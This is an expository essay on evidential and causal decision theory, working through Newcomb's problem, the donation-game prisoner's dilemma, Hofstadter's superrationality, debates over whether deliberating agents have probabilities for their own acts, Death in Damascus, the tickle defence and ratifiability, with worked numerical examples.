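# Can an evidential agent treat its own decision as evidence about agents like it?

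## How an agent's own choice becomes evidence about others

According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it or, more loosely, the act it would be happiest to learn it was going to perform. According to its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose effects are best in expectation and ignore anything the act indicates but does not cause. The two theories usually recommend the same act, because when an act is evidence of a good outcome, it usually helps cause that outcome. They can disagree when an act is evidence of something it cannot affect. Another agent's decision is a common example. If two agents reason alike about the same problem, each can learn something about the other's decision from its own.

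### The two formulas

Evidence here means conditional probability. The probability of a state S given an act A is

P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A),

and it has a value only when P(A) is above zero. A high conditional probability need not reflect any influence of one event on the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* entry gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias, where heads on one toss is evidence for heads on the next. Suppose the coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 80% of the time or one that lands heads 20% of the time. Before any toss, the probability of heads is 0.5. The probability of two heads in a row is 0.34, so after one head the probability of another is 0.34 / 0.5 = 0.68. The earlier toss did nothing to the later one. Both depend on the bias, and the earlier toss gives information about it.

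The two theories weight outcomes by different probabilities:

EDT: EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) × U(A and Sᵢ)

CDT: EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) × U(A and Kᵢ)

EU is expected utility, and U measures how much the agent values an outcome. In the EDT formula, the Sᵢ are possible states of the world, and the weight on each depends on the act the agent is evaluating. The CDT formula is one of several and comes from a 1981 paper by the philosopher David Lewis. Its Kᵢ are "dependency hypotheses", full accounts of which things the agent's acts influence and how. The agent gives each Kᵢ the same weight whichever act it is evaluating.

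Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969, is the standard case where EDT and CDT disagree. An agent sees a transparent box holding £1,000 and an opaque box, and may take the opaque box or both. A reliable predictor has already put £1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty if it expected the agent to take both. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers an agent who is 95% confident in the prediction. For an EDT agent, one box is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and both are worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000, so it takes one. A CDT agent reasons that the million is already either there or not. If p is its probability that the million is there, one box is worth 1,000,000p and both are worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so it takes both whatever p is. Neal (2026) observes in *When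 to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that philosophers have argued about this for fifty-seven years without reaching a consensus, and sides with taking both boxes for any predictor that could exist today.

### The donation game

A prisoner's dilemma puts a second player where Newcomb's problem has a predictor. Each player can cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The donation game is the simplest version. A player who cooperates pays a cost c to give the other a benefit b, with b greater than c, and a player who defects pays nothing and gives nothing. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* illustrates it with two men whose blood each contains a factor that the other lacks, and who must each decide whether to donate. With c = 1 and b = 2, the agent's own payoffs are these:

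| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | b − c = 1 | −c = −1 |
| Agent defects | b = 2 | 0 |

An EDT agent needs two conditional probabilities to play this game: the probability that the other cooperates given that the agent does, P(C | C), and the probability that the other cooperates given that the agent defects, P(C | D). If the agent cooperates, it pays c for certain and receives b with probability P(C | C). If it defects, it pays nothing and receives b with probability P(C | D). So

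EU(cooperate) = b × P(C | C) − c

EU(defect) = b × P(C | D)

and cooperating is better exactly when b × [P(C | C) − P(C | D)] is greater than c. Call the difference in brackets the strength of dependence, d. An EDT agent then cooperates exactly when

d > c/b,

which for the payoffs above means d > 1/2. At exactly one half it is indifferent.

The overall chance that the other player cooperates doesn't affect the agent's choice. Suppose an agent thinks the other player will cooperate with probability 0.95 if the agent cooperates and 0.60 if it defects. The other player is likely to cooperate either way, but the difference d is only 0.35, so the agent defects, with an expected value of 1.2 against 0.9 for cooperating. With probabilities of 0.60 and 0.05, the other player is less likely to cooperate, but d is 0.55, so the agent cooperates, with an expected value of 0.2 against 0.1 for defecting.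 A CDT agent uses the same probability q that the other player cooperates for both acts, so it compares bq − c with bq and always defects.

The rule is this simple because defecting saves exactly c whatever the other player does, which isn't true in other prisoner's dilemmas. In a version from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, two prisoners each serve five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight years. Confessing therefore saves three years if the partner confesses but only one if the partner stays silent. An agent who is 80% confident that its partner will match its choice expects to serve 2.4 years if it stays silent and 4 if it confesses, so under EDT it stays silent. But in this game the same d can lead to different choices. With d = 0.3, an EDT agent stays silent if it thinks its partner will stay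 silent with probability 1 given its own silence and 0.7 given its own confession, and it confesses if those probabilities are 0.3 and 0.

Biologists know the donation-game condition as Hamilton's rule, after W. D. Hamilton's work on the evolution of altruism. Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”*, derived it from the expected-utility formula of Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* is the classic statement of EDT. Skyrms replaced an agent's beliefs with frequencies in a population, so that P(C | C) became the share of cooperators' partners who also cooperate. Cooperation then has the higher fitness exactly when the difference between the two conditional frequencies, times the benefit, exceeds the cost. Garay, Varga and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix games between full siblings in Mendelian populations*, found that when full siblings, whose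 relatedness is one half, play the donation game, the classical rule determines whether cooperation or defection is stable. With c = 1 and b = 2, siblings would be at the threshold.

The algebra is the same in both fields, but the probabilities come from different sources. A biologist can measure them by counting the pairs of animals that meet, whereas a deliberating agent has to estimate P(C | C) and P(C | D) itself, partly from what it knows of its own reasoning, before it has finished reasoning.

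### Copies, strangers and imperfect replicas

Dependence is strongest when the other player is an exact copy of the agent in the same situation. Then P(C | C) = 1 and P(C | D) = 0, so d = 1. Only two of the table's four cells can occur. Cooperating is worth 1 and defecting 0, so the EDT agent cooperates. It would cooperate whenever the cost c is below the benefit b, because c/b is then less than d. If the other player is a stranger whose choice has no connection to the agent's, P(C | C) = P(C | D), so d = 0 and the EDT agent defects, as a CDT agent would. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a framework for learning agents that model themselves as part of their world, uses two copies of an AI agent to make the same contrast with causal reasoning.

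Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, showed how close the case of the copy is to Newcomb's problem. He argued that the prediction need not come before the choice, so long as the choice has no effect on it. Nobody even has to make a prediction if the million depends on some process whose outcome could have served as one. The best such process is a simulation, in which a replica of the agent faces a replica of the agent's problem. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same predicament, in this case the other prisoner. Lewis's prisoners can each take a thousand dollars, and each gets a million if the other declines the thousand. This is a donation game with c = 1,000 and b = 1,000,000, except that every payoff is a thousand dollars higher.

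EDT and CDT can conflict even when the replica often fails to match the agent. Lewis averaged the agent's probability that the replica matches it if it takes the thousand and its probability that the replica matches it if it declines. He showed that EDT and CDT conflict whenever this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. In the donation game, the average is (1 + d)/2 and r is c/b, so the condition is again d > c/b. For Lewis's sums, the average must exceed only 0.5005, barely better than a coin flip. For c = 1 and b = 2, it must exceed 0.75. The conflict can therefore arise in realistic cases, and Lewis thought that real prisoners' dilemmas were "deplorably common".

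Lewis would have defected even against a partner certain to decide alike, because his partner would cooperate or not regardless of what he did. The textbook's argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem also applies here. A friend who could see the other player's choice would advise defecting in either case, so the agent may as well defect without hearing the advice. An evidentialist can point out that agents who cooperate with their copies end up with 1 and agents who defect end up with 0. Causal theorists reply that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but flying business class did not make them rich, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* puts it in the case of Newcomb's problem. On this view, the cooperators were lucky in their partners and needlessly incurred the cost c. The two sides disagree about whether an agent should weigh its options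 by what it would expect on learning its choice or by what the choice would cause, and more facts about the copy will not resolve this.

Not everyone accepts Lewis's identification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry cites Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez for arguments that the two puzzles differ significantly. Neal also separates them, and recommends defecting. Neal allows one-boxing on causal grounds when a predictor achieves near-perfect accuracy by simulating the agent's thoughts, because the agent cannot then tell whether it is the original or the simulation whose choice determines what goes in the box. That reasoning gives two copies in a donation game no reason to donate, because whichever copy an agent is, its donation goes to the other one, and it cares only about its own payoff.

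### Superrationality

In a June 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), Hofstadter reached the opposite conclusion from Lewis without assuming that the players are copies of each other. His players have only their rationality in common. If reasoning alone determines the answer to a symmetric problem, every rational player will arrive at it, just as two schoolchildren in different counties will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. So either all the players cooperate or all defect, and since each prefers the first outcome, each cooperates. Hofstadter called such players superrational and defined them recursively, as thinkers who take into account that they belong to a group of superrational thinkers.

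The arithmetic comparison also explains how one person's thinking can be evidence about another's without influencing it. A girl who has written 49 checks her work and changes her answer to 39. She now expects to find 39 in the other children's envelopes as well, although nothing inside them has changed.

Hofstadter tried the dilemma on twenty friends, each of whom made a single choice that applied against each of the other nineteen. Universal cooperation would have paid everyone $57 and universal defection $19. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so defectors received $43 each and cooperators $15. Even the cooperators mostly had reasons other than the argument, such as not wanting to go on record as a defector. The result shows that a clever person in 1983 could not safely assume d = 1 among other clever people, though it does not refute the argument, which is about ideal reasoners.

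One of the friends, Scott Buresh, came closest to using his own mind as evidence. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and estimated that six or seven of the twenty would cooperate. He calculated that defecting would then pay about three times as much as cooperating, so he defected. His estimate was very good. But if he was typical, the others would have made the same calculation and defected too, which would have made his estimate wrong. Hofstadter complained that Buresh stopped one step too early, though it is less clear where he should have stopped.

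### The circle

The other agent's choice depends on how it thinks agents like this one behave. This agent's decision is evidence about those agents, and this agent bases its decision on that evidence.

One question is whether the update is well defined. P(C | C), the probability that the other agent cooperates given that this one does, has the agent's probability of its own cooperation in the denominator. If the agent is already certain that it will defect, the denominator is zero and the conditional probability is undefined. Some philosophers also deny that an agent can assign a probability to its own choice while deliberating.

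An agent that keeps repeating the update may never settle on a choice. Martin Gardner, who also took part in Hofstadter's experiment, complained of "endless regresses" in which everyone does X, so he should do Y, but the others will anticipate that and do Z. The agent settles only if it reaches a fixed point, a prediction of its own choice that remains correct after it has reasoned from that prediction.

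If the reasoning does settle, it might still have settled on a different choice. Hofstadter describes a game in which twenty people each sit before a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but a single push leaves those who refrained with nothing. A player sure that the other nineteen will refrain should refrain, and a player sure that someone will push should push, so either prediction comes true if everyone reasons from it. Hofstadter feared that the slightest doubt would lead the whole group to push. With these payoffs, however, if each of the others independently has a 1% chance of pushing, refraining is still worth about $826 on average. Pushing becomes the better choice only when that chance passes roughly 11%, so a group that begins with small doubts can keep refraining unless its members' reasoning about one another makes those doubts grow.

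## An agent asked to bet on its own choice

Suppose an agent is still deciding whether to cooperate in a donation game when a bookmaker offers it a ticket that pays 1 if it cooperates. The highest price someone will pay for such a ticket normally shows how probable they think the event is, so someone who would pay up to 0.45 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains thinks rain is 45% likely. But this agent can make its ticket win by cooperating, so the price it would pay may show nothing about what it expects to do. Some philosophers go further and deny that a deliberating agent can have any probability for its own act. If they are right, EDT may have a problem, because the usual definition of P(C | C) divides by the probability that the agent cooperates.

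The slogan for this view, "deliberation crowds out prediction", comes from Isaac Levi, and Wolfgang Spohn argued for a version of the view in 1977. Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* distinguishes a weak thesis, that a deliberating agent cannot be certain which act it will choose, from a strong one, that it cannot have any probability for its acts.

The strong thesis also restricts the agent's opinions about other people. Suppose the agent thinks the other player will cooperate with probability 0.60 if it cooperates and 0.05 if it defects. If it also gives the other player an overall probability of 0.27 of cooperating, its probability of its own cooperation must be (0.27 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.4. So if the thesis rules out the 0.4, it also rules out the 0.27. Hájek makes this point about a twin who faces the same decision, in *Deliberation Welcomes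 Prediction*, a long attack on the strong thesis. A defender can accept the consequence, but it is strange that someone would have to give up an opinion about a twin when they start to deliberate.

### The betting arguments

Spohn's betting argument is easiest to see with an agent that expects 0.9 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting. A ticket that pays only if the agent cooperates is worth buying if its net gain is more than 0.3, because cooperating then becomes the better act. If the ticket costs 0.8 and pays 1.2, the net gain is 0.4, so the agent buys it and cooperates. If it costs 0.2 and pays 0.3, the net gain is only 0.1, so the agent declines it and defects. The price is two thirds of the prize in both cases, so the agent is responding to the net gain and not to the ratio of price to prize, which is called the betting rate. If a probability is a betting rate, the agent has no probability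 for its own act.

Levi argued instead that the betting rates would go to 0 and 1. The same agent prefers to defect, so it could buy a ticket that pays 1 if it defects, then defect and lose nothing even at a price of 1. Its betting rate is therefore 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, and if these are its probabilities, it is certain that it will defect. Levi also held that an act the agent is certain it won't perform is not an option for it. Only the best act would then be an option, and a rule to choose the best option would exclude nothing. Levi gave up act probabilities to keep the rules of choice from becoming empty. An evidentialist has a further reason to reject these probabilities, since P(C | C) would be undefined if cooperating had probability 0.

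Rabinowicz replied that an agent may be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but should not accelerate if there is some doubt that the car will swerve. Similarly, an agent with any doubt that it will defect should not pay 1 for a ticket that pays 1 if it defects. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answered that the agent has no such doubt, because buying the ticket and defecting is a single option that the agent is sure to carry out if it chooses it. That may be right about the case Levi had in mind. But then the agent would pay 1 for the ticket as part of a plan to defect, and that price doesn't measure how likely the agent thought it was to defect before it had a plan.

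Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, diagnose the problem similarly. Frank Ramsey, who founded the modern theory of subjective probability in the 1920s, measured beliefs by choices among gambles. When an agent gambles on its own present choice, the gamble only adds a fixed sum to the payoff of an act, so the agent's response reveals what it prefers. Ramsey's model can't represent the probabilities of an agent's own acts, though Liu and Price note that it is trivial to build a larger model that can.

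Rabinowicz also built a stronger version of Spohn's argument, in which the agent need not be certain that it will follow its bet. An agent that was unlikely to cooperate becomes more likely to do so once someone offers it a generous bet on cooperation, so the offer changes the probability that the bet was meant to measure. Rabinowicz accepted that a deliberating agent therefore has no betting rates for its options, but concluded only that an agent can have probabilities without matching betting rates. Hájek gives an example that involves no deliberation. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but a bet that paid a million dollars for falling asleep would probably keep him awake. It would be odd to conclude that he has no opinion about whether he will sleep. The betting arguments show that an ordinary bet is a bad way to measure act probabilities, but they don't show that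 agents lack such probabilities.

Rabinowicz describes what may be a better way to measure the probability an agent assigns to its own choice. The agent commits to trading a ticket at a stated price without any idea whether it will buy or sell. Suppose it thinks it is 70% likely to cooperate, and the ticket pays 1 if it does. At a price of 0.6 it expects to lose 0.1 as the seller, and at 0.8 it expects to lose 0.1 as the buyer. An agent that guards against the worse role will accept only at 0.7, and the commitment gives it no extra motive to cooperate or defect. The method is fragile, because any hint about which role it will have gives the agent such a motive, and under Levi's own rule for choice under uncertainty the agent would refuse the commitment.

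### Whether act probabilities have any use

Spohn also gave a simpler argument that a decision maker chooses the act it likes most, "be its probability as it may", so there is no reason to attribute to the decision maker probabilities for its own acts. Levi agrees that these probabilities are useless in deliberation, but allows that an agent could have them without being incoherent.

Rabinowicz answered that useless beliefs can still be harmless. An agent that had good evidence yesterday about what it would choose today still has that evidence when it begins to deliberate, so it is hard to see why its opinion about its choice should disappear. That opinion may also help it decide which options deserve much thought. Hájek adds that probabilities represent uncertainty whether or not anyone acts on them, and that game theorists use act probabilities in standard concepts such as correlated equilibrium.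 Someone deliberating over a wine list can surely judge that they are more likely to order the red than to order petrol.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think much of this dispute is about words. They imagine Miss Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. She found new evidence at lunch and is now pacing the garden, thinking it over. One could say she still has a credence of 75%, since she remembers it, or that she has none until she has finished thinking. Which description is right depends on whether "credence" means a stored estimate or one she is currently prepared to act on. "Deliberation" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the whole process from first inclination to final decision or only the step in which the agent makes up its mind.

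On their account, this explains most of the disagreement between Levi and James Joyce, a causal decision theorist who defends act probabilities. Joyce counts a partly formed intention as a belief about what one will do, and Levi does not. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), Joyce argued that such beliefs are so close to the causes of the act that an agent can create evidence about its choice strong enough to outweigh earlier correlations. But Joyce rejects any reasoning of the form "I am likely to do this, so I should", which is much of what Levi wanted to exclude.

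Liu and Price still find something right in the slogan. A guest whose host asks "Will you have toast?" normally answers by deciding whether to have toast, not by consulting a record of past breakfasts. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, illustrates the difference with two people who each have a 30% chance of running a marathon. The first has kept 30% of her past exercise resolutions, and the second needs to win a place in a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the first runner would be mistaken to treat giving up as something that might simply happen to her, like losing a lottery. She can use her record to plan better training, but she decides whether to give up.

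So an agent shouldn't treat the probability of an act as a reason for performing it, and it can't measure that probability with an ordinary bet, but neither point rules out its having the probability. We also don't have to settle whether agents can have such probabilities before using EDT. Jeffrey's original version assigned probabilities to acts, but Rabinowicz and Levi agree that one can calculate expected utilities using only the probabilities of outcomes given acts. Hájek would treat these conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios of unconditional probabilities.

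To apply EDT, the agent needs the probability of each prediction given its choice. Levi observed that descriptions of Newcomb's problem often give instead the probability that people choose one box given that the predictor expected them to. To convert one into the other, the agent needs a probability for each prediction, which also commits it to probabilities for its own acts. Levi concluded that such cases are not proper decision problems. An agent avoids this difficulty if it starts with the predictor's success rates among people who took one box and among people who took both.

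### Why predicting the act leaves EDT's values alone

Suppose, then, that an agent does have act probabilities and revises them as it deliberates. The standard rule for such a revision is Jeffrey conditioning, which covers experiences that shift the probabilities of some possibilities without making any of them certain. Here the possibilities are the agent's acts. If P is its old probability function and P′ its new one, the rule gives, for every state S and act A,

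P′(S and A) = P′(A) × P(S | A).

Dividing both sides by P′(A), provided that it is above zero, gives

P′(S | A) = P(S | A).

The probability of each state given each act is the same as before. EDT's formula uses only these probabilities and the agent's utilities, so the expected utility of each act is also the same. The agent can go from thinking it will probably defect to thinking it will probably cooperate without changing its mind about which act is better.

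The overall probability of a state does change, because it is an average over the acts: P′(S) = Σ P′(A) × P(S | A). CDT uses this average. In the donation game with c = 1, b = 2 and conditional probabilities of 0.60 and 0.05, the values are:

| Agent's probability of cooperating | Probability that the other cooperates | EDT: cooperate / defect | CDT: cooperate / defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.215 | 0.2 / 0.1 | −0.57 / 0.43 |
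| 0.9 | 0.545 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.09 / 1.09 |

As a CDT agent becomes more confident that it will cooperate, it also becomes more confident that the other player will. Defecting is still better by exactly 1, so this change in belief doesn't affect its choice here, though it does in other problems.

### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the best-known example in 1978. A traveller must choose between staying in Damascus and going to Aleppo. Death has already predicted the choice and is waiting in the predicted city. Suppose that the prediction is 90% reliable whichever city the traveller chooses, that surviving is worth 100 and dying 0, and that the journey to Aleppo subtracts 8 from either value.

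If p is the traveller's probability of staying, the probability that Death is in Damascus is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. A traveller who follows CDT values the two acts as follows:

EU(stay) = 100 × (0.9 − 0.8p) = 90 − 80p

EU(go) = 100 × (0.1 + 0.8p) − 8 = 2 + 80p

| Probability of staying | Probability that Death is in Damascus | CDT: stay / go | EDT: stay / go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 26 / 66 | 10 / 2 |
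| 0.55 | 0.54 | 46 / 46 | 10 / 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 74 / 18 | 10 / 2 |

A CDT traveller who expects to stay in Damascus thinks that Death is probably there and prefers to go to Aleppo. Once the traveller expects to go, Aleppo looks more dangerous and the preference reverses. A traveller who became certain, at every step, of choosing the act that currently looked better would switch back and forth forever. An EDT traveller stays in Damascus throughout, because Death is 90% likely to be in either city, given that the traveller chooses it, and staying saves the cost of the journey.

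A more cautious CDT traveller can settle. In Brian Skyrms's 1990 model, an agent gradually raises the probability of acts that are better than its current average prospect and lowers that of worse ones. One version multiplies each act's probability by its expected utility and divides by the average, with utilities measured from the worst outcome. Starting from 0.8, the traveller's probability of staying falls to about 0.65, then 0.58, 0.56 and 0.55, where the two acts are equally good and the traveller has no reason to change further.

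Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, argued that CDT agents should act only after reaching such a point. An agent who acts sooner ignores readily available evidence about what their acts would cause, like a blackjack player who asks for another card without looking at their face-down card. At the resting point the traveller may do either, though both choices will bring regret. Fusco (2023) defended CDT against a challenge from Adam Elga by drawing on the same fact, that the values CDT assigns to acts depend on the decision.

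The resting point is uncomfortable because the traveller values each act at 46 while knowing that 90% of the people who choose either city die there. Joyce objects in return that an EDT agent evaluates staying as if it were certain to stay and going as if it were certain to go, and at least one of these suppositions conflicts with what it believes about its own choice. But evaluating the acts this way is also why its values don't change.

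### When EDT's values do move

The proof for EDT is short because Jeffrey conditioning on the acts assumes that whatever changed the agent's opinion about its act gives it no further evidence about the state. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, calls this "free" updating and contrasts it with "constrained" updating, in which the agent holds fixed the probability of each act given each state.

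Joyce's example is Andy Egan's Murder Lesion, in which the agent is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. About 30% of people have a brain lesion that makes them more willing to shoot but also makes them miss. Of those with the lesion, 70% shoot, and of those without it, 10% shoot. A hit is worth 10, a miss −10 and not shooting 0. The probability of a lesion given shooting is 75%, so the EDT value of shooting is −5. Under free updating, this value stays the same whatever probability the agent assigns to shooting. Under constrained updating, the agent can raise its probability of shooting to 40% only by raising its probability of having the lesion to 50%. The probability of a lesion given shooting then rises to 87.5%, and the EDT value of shooting falls to −7.5.

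That change doesn't alter the agent's choice, but constrained updating can alter it in a donation game. Suppose an agent holds fixed that it will cooperate with probability 0.8 if the other player cooperates and 0.2 if the other player defects. If it starts out thinking the other player is equally likely to do either, the strength of dependence d is 0.6. This is above the threshold of 1/2, so the agent prefers to cooperate and raises its probability of cooperating to, say, 0.74. With the 0.8 and 0.2 fixed, it must now think the other player is 90% likely to cooperate. The probability that the other player cooperates is then about 0.97 if the agent cooperates and 0.69 if it defects, so d falls to 0.28 and the agent prefers to defect. As it becomes more confident that it will defect, d rises again and cooperation becomes better, which puts this EDT agent in the same position as the CDT traveller.

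Joyce leaned towards constrained updating in the lesion case but had no principled argument against free updating. In 2011, Joyce pointed out that constrained updating has an awkward consequence. An agent whose act probabilities must stay between fixed limits can never become confident that it will do what it thinks best, even when one act is better in every state. The agent in the donation game, for example, can never be more than 80% sure that it will cooperate.

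The two kinds of updating differ in what the agent learns. In the constrained case, it treats its own inclination as evidence about the other player over and above the evidence that its act would provide. In general, if an agent learns some fact E, its EDT values are sure to stay the same when

P(S | A and E) = P(S | A)

for every state and act, which is to say that the act screens off E from the state. A bare prediction of the act meets this condition, so predicting its own choice is not enough to start an EDT agent on a regress. Learning its reasons or its policy may be enough, because these can bear on the other player even once the act is known. Suppose that the agent with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.05 discovers that it was inclined to cooperate for a reason that the other player probably doesn't share. P(C | C) might fall to 0.30, which reduces d to 0.25, and the agent now prefers to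 defect. It also has a new reason for its choice, and if the other player is likely to share that one, d may change again.

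## An agent that already knows how it reasons

The smoking lesion, the best-known objection to EDT, looks weaker once the agent can examine its own motives. In this imaginary case, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes cancer and makes people more likely to smoke. Someone who enjoys smoking and doesn't know whether they have the lesion is deciding whether to smoke. Abstaining would not remove a lesion, so CDT recommends smoking. But smoking is evidence of having the lesion, so EDT appears to recommend abstaining.

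Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, tell the same story about a parasite that makes people want to pet kittens. In their example, put in terms of smoking, half of all people have the lesion, and 80% of people with it smoke, compared with 20% of people without it. Smoking is worth 1 and the illness −10. An EDT agent gives itself an 80% chance of having the lesion if it smokes and 20% if it abstains, so it calculates an expected value of −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining. A CDT agent uses 50% for both acts and gets −4 for smoking and −5 for abstaining.

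According to the tickle defence, the EDT calculation leaves out something the agent knows. If the lesion leads people to smoke by giving them an urge, the agent can notice whether it has the urge. Suppose that it does, that 80% of people with the urge have the lesion, and that the lesion affects the choice in no other way. The urge then screens off the act from the lesion, meaning that the chance of a lesion is 80% whether or not the agent smokes. Smoking is still worth −7, but abstaining is now worth −8, so the EDT agent smokes.

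Ellery Eells, who developed the defence in the early 1980s, extended it to cases without a noticeable urge. As Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Eells assumed that a common cause can influence a rational agent's choice only by giving the agent beliefs and desires that make the act look best. An agent that knows its beliefs and desires (its "metatickle", in Eells's term) already knows everything about the common cause that its act could reveal. In a donation game, such an agent would learn nothing new about the other player from its own choice. The strength of dependence d would be zero, and an EDT agent would defect, just as a CDT agent does.

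### Models of deliberation

Eells assumed that the agent gains the self-knowledge it needs. In 1982 Skyrms asked whether deliberation would produce that self-knowledge. Skyrms's agent changes its act probabilities gradually, like the cautious traveller in Death in Damascus, but it uses the acts' EDT values to do so and stops when those values are equal. If it learned only about its act, the probabilities of the states given each act would stay fixed, as they do under Jeffrey conditioning, and in Newcomb's problem it would almost always end up taking one box. To represent Eells's idea, Skyrms let the dependence between act and state shrink as the agent becomes surer of its choice, and vanish when it is certain.

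In the donation game with c = 1 and b = 2, let p be the agent's probability of cooperating and suppose that d = 4p(1 − p). Then d is 1 when the agent is undecided (p = 0.5) and 0 when it is certain what it will do. Cooperating is better when d is above 1/2, which is when p lies between about 0.15 and 0.85. An agent that starts at p = 0.5 leans more towards cooperating until p reaches about 0.85, where the two acts are equally good. If p rose any higher, d would drop below 1/2 and the agent would prefer to defect, which would bring p back down. An agent that starts below 0.15 becomes certain that it will defect. So EDT and CDT agree for some starting points, while from others the EDT agent stays at about 0.85, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts", as Skyrms put it.

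Eells replied in 1984 with a model in which the agent also feels some urgency to decide, and so does not stay undecided. Huttegger objects that urgency is not part of EDT, so the model is a new theory rather than a defence of EDT. It is also unclear why urgency should push the agent towards two boxes rather than one.

Huttegger's own reply changes the assumption about when the dependence disappears. Skyrms tied its disappearance to certainty about the act, but an agent could learn all there is to learn about its attitudes and still be undecided. In Huttegger's model, the two conditional probabilities therefore move towards each other whatever the agent expects to do. In the notation of the donation game:

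- while P(C | C) is above P(C | D), P(C | C) falls and P(C | D) rises
- while P(C | C) is below P(C | D), P(C | C) rises and P(C | D) falls
- once they are equal, they stay equal.

Meanwhile the agent keeps raising the probability of the act that currently looks better. Suppose that d starts at 0.8 and halves at each step. At first the agent raises the probability of cooperating, but d then falls to 0.4, below the threshold, and from then on the agent raises the probability of defecting until it is certain that it will defect. In Newcomb's problem, Huttegger's agent may likewise lean towards taking one box at first, but it ends up certain that it will take both. Unlike Skyrms's agent, it doesn't stop deliberating when the two acts are equally good. Huttegger sees no reason why a tie should end deliberation while the agent can still learn from its own attitudes, and the slightest further fall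 in d breaks the tie.

The result follows almost directly from the assumption that d goes to zero, so it matters when an agent should expect that to happen. Huttegger says an agent should expect it when it acts "with integrity", meaning that its choice depends only on its beliefs, its desires and a decision rule that it endorses. If the agent instead believes that a predictor knows something about its decision-making that it can't find out for itself, some dependence can remain, and the agent may take one box. Lewis had made a similar point against Eells. He granted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge never faces a Newcomb problem, but he thought decision theory should also advise agents who cannot tell exactly how strong their desires are. Huttegger answers that applying CDT also requires a great deal of an agent, and that a comparison should use the best version of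 each theory.

How much self-knowledge is enough depends on the payoffs. The threshold for d is 1/2 in this donation game but only 0.001 in Newcomb's problem with boxes worth a thousand and a million. A very small hidden influence on the agent's choice could therefore keep it taking one box in that problem.

The tickle defence works less well when the other agent is an exact copy. An agent that is certain its copy will match it gives a mismatch probability zero. Skyrms (1990) points out in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that deliberation cannot coherently raise that probability above zero. If it did, a bookmaker could buy a ticket on a mismatch from the agent for nothing and later sell it back at a positive price, so the agent would lose money whatever happened. So d stays at 1 as long as both acts remain possible. However well the agent knows its beliefs and desires, it doesn't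 yet know what they will lead it to do, and the copy will do the same.

Skyrms used the same reasoning to prove that no coherent, continuous model of deliberation makes EDT and CDT agree in every case. In the example behind the proof, a demon has perfectly predicted whether the agent will choose act A or act B, and has arranged a reward for the predicted act only, worth 1 if it is A and 2 if it is B. EDT values A at 1 and B at 2 throughout deliberation. Yet if the agent becomes certain that it will choose A, switching to B would get it nothing, so CDT favours A even though EDT ranks B higher.

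### Ratifiable acts

Richard Jeffrey had another way to bring EDT closer to CDT. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*, he proposed that an agent should choose an act that is ratifiable, one that still looks best on the supposition that the agent has finally decided on it. Skyrms makes this precise by defining the value of an act B on the supposition of an act A:

U(B | A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ | A) × U(B and Kᵢ)

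where the Kᵢ are states that the agent's acts do not influence. A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as high as U(B | A) for every alternative B. In other words, the agent takes the beliefs it would have after deciding on A and asks whether some other act would do better, given those beliefs. In a donation game against an exact copy, the values are:

| Supposed decision | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
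|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| Defect | −1 | 0 |

If the agent supposes that it has decided to cooperate, it expects the copy to cooperate, and defecting would get it 2 instead of 1. Defecting is also better if it supposes that it has decided to defect. So only defection is ratifiable, and two copies that insist on ratifiable acts get 0 each.

An evidentialist can object to the 2 in the table. The agent gets 2 only if it decides to cooperate and then defects while its copy cooperates. That never happens if the copy matches what the agent does, and not just what it decides. The calculation also relies on a causal judgement about which facts the agent's acts don't affect. Skyrms argues that the definition has to rely on such a judgement, because at the moment of choice the rejected act has probability zero and its EDT value is undefined. A version of the test that used only EDT values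 would therefore make no sense.

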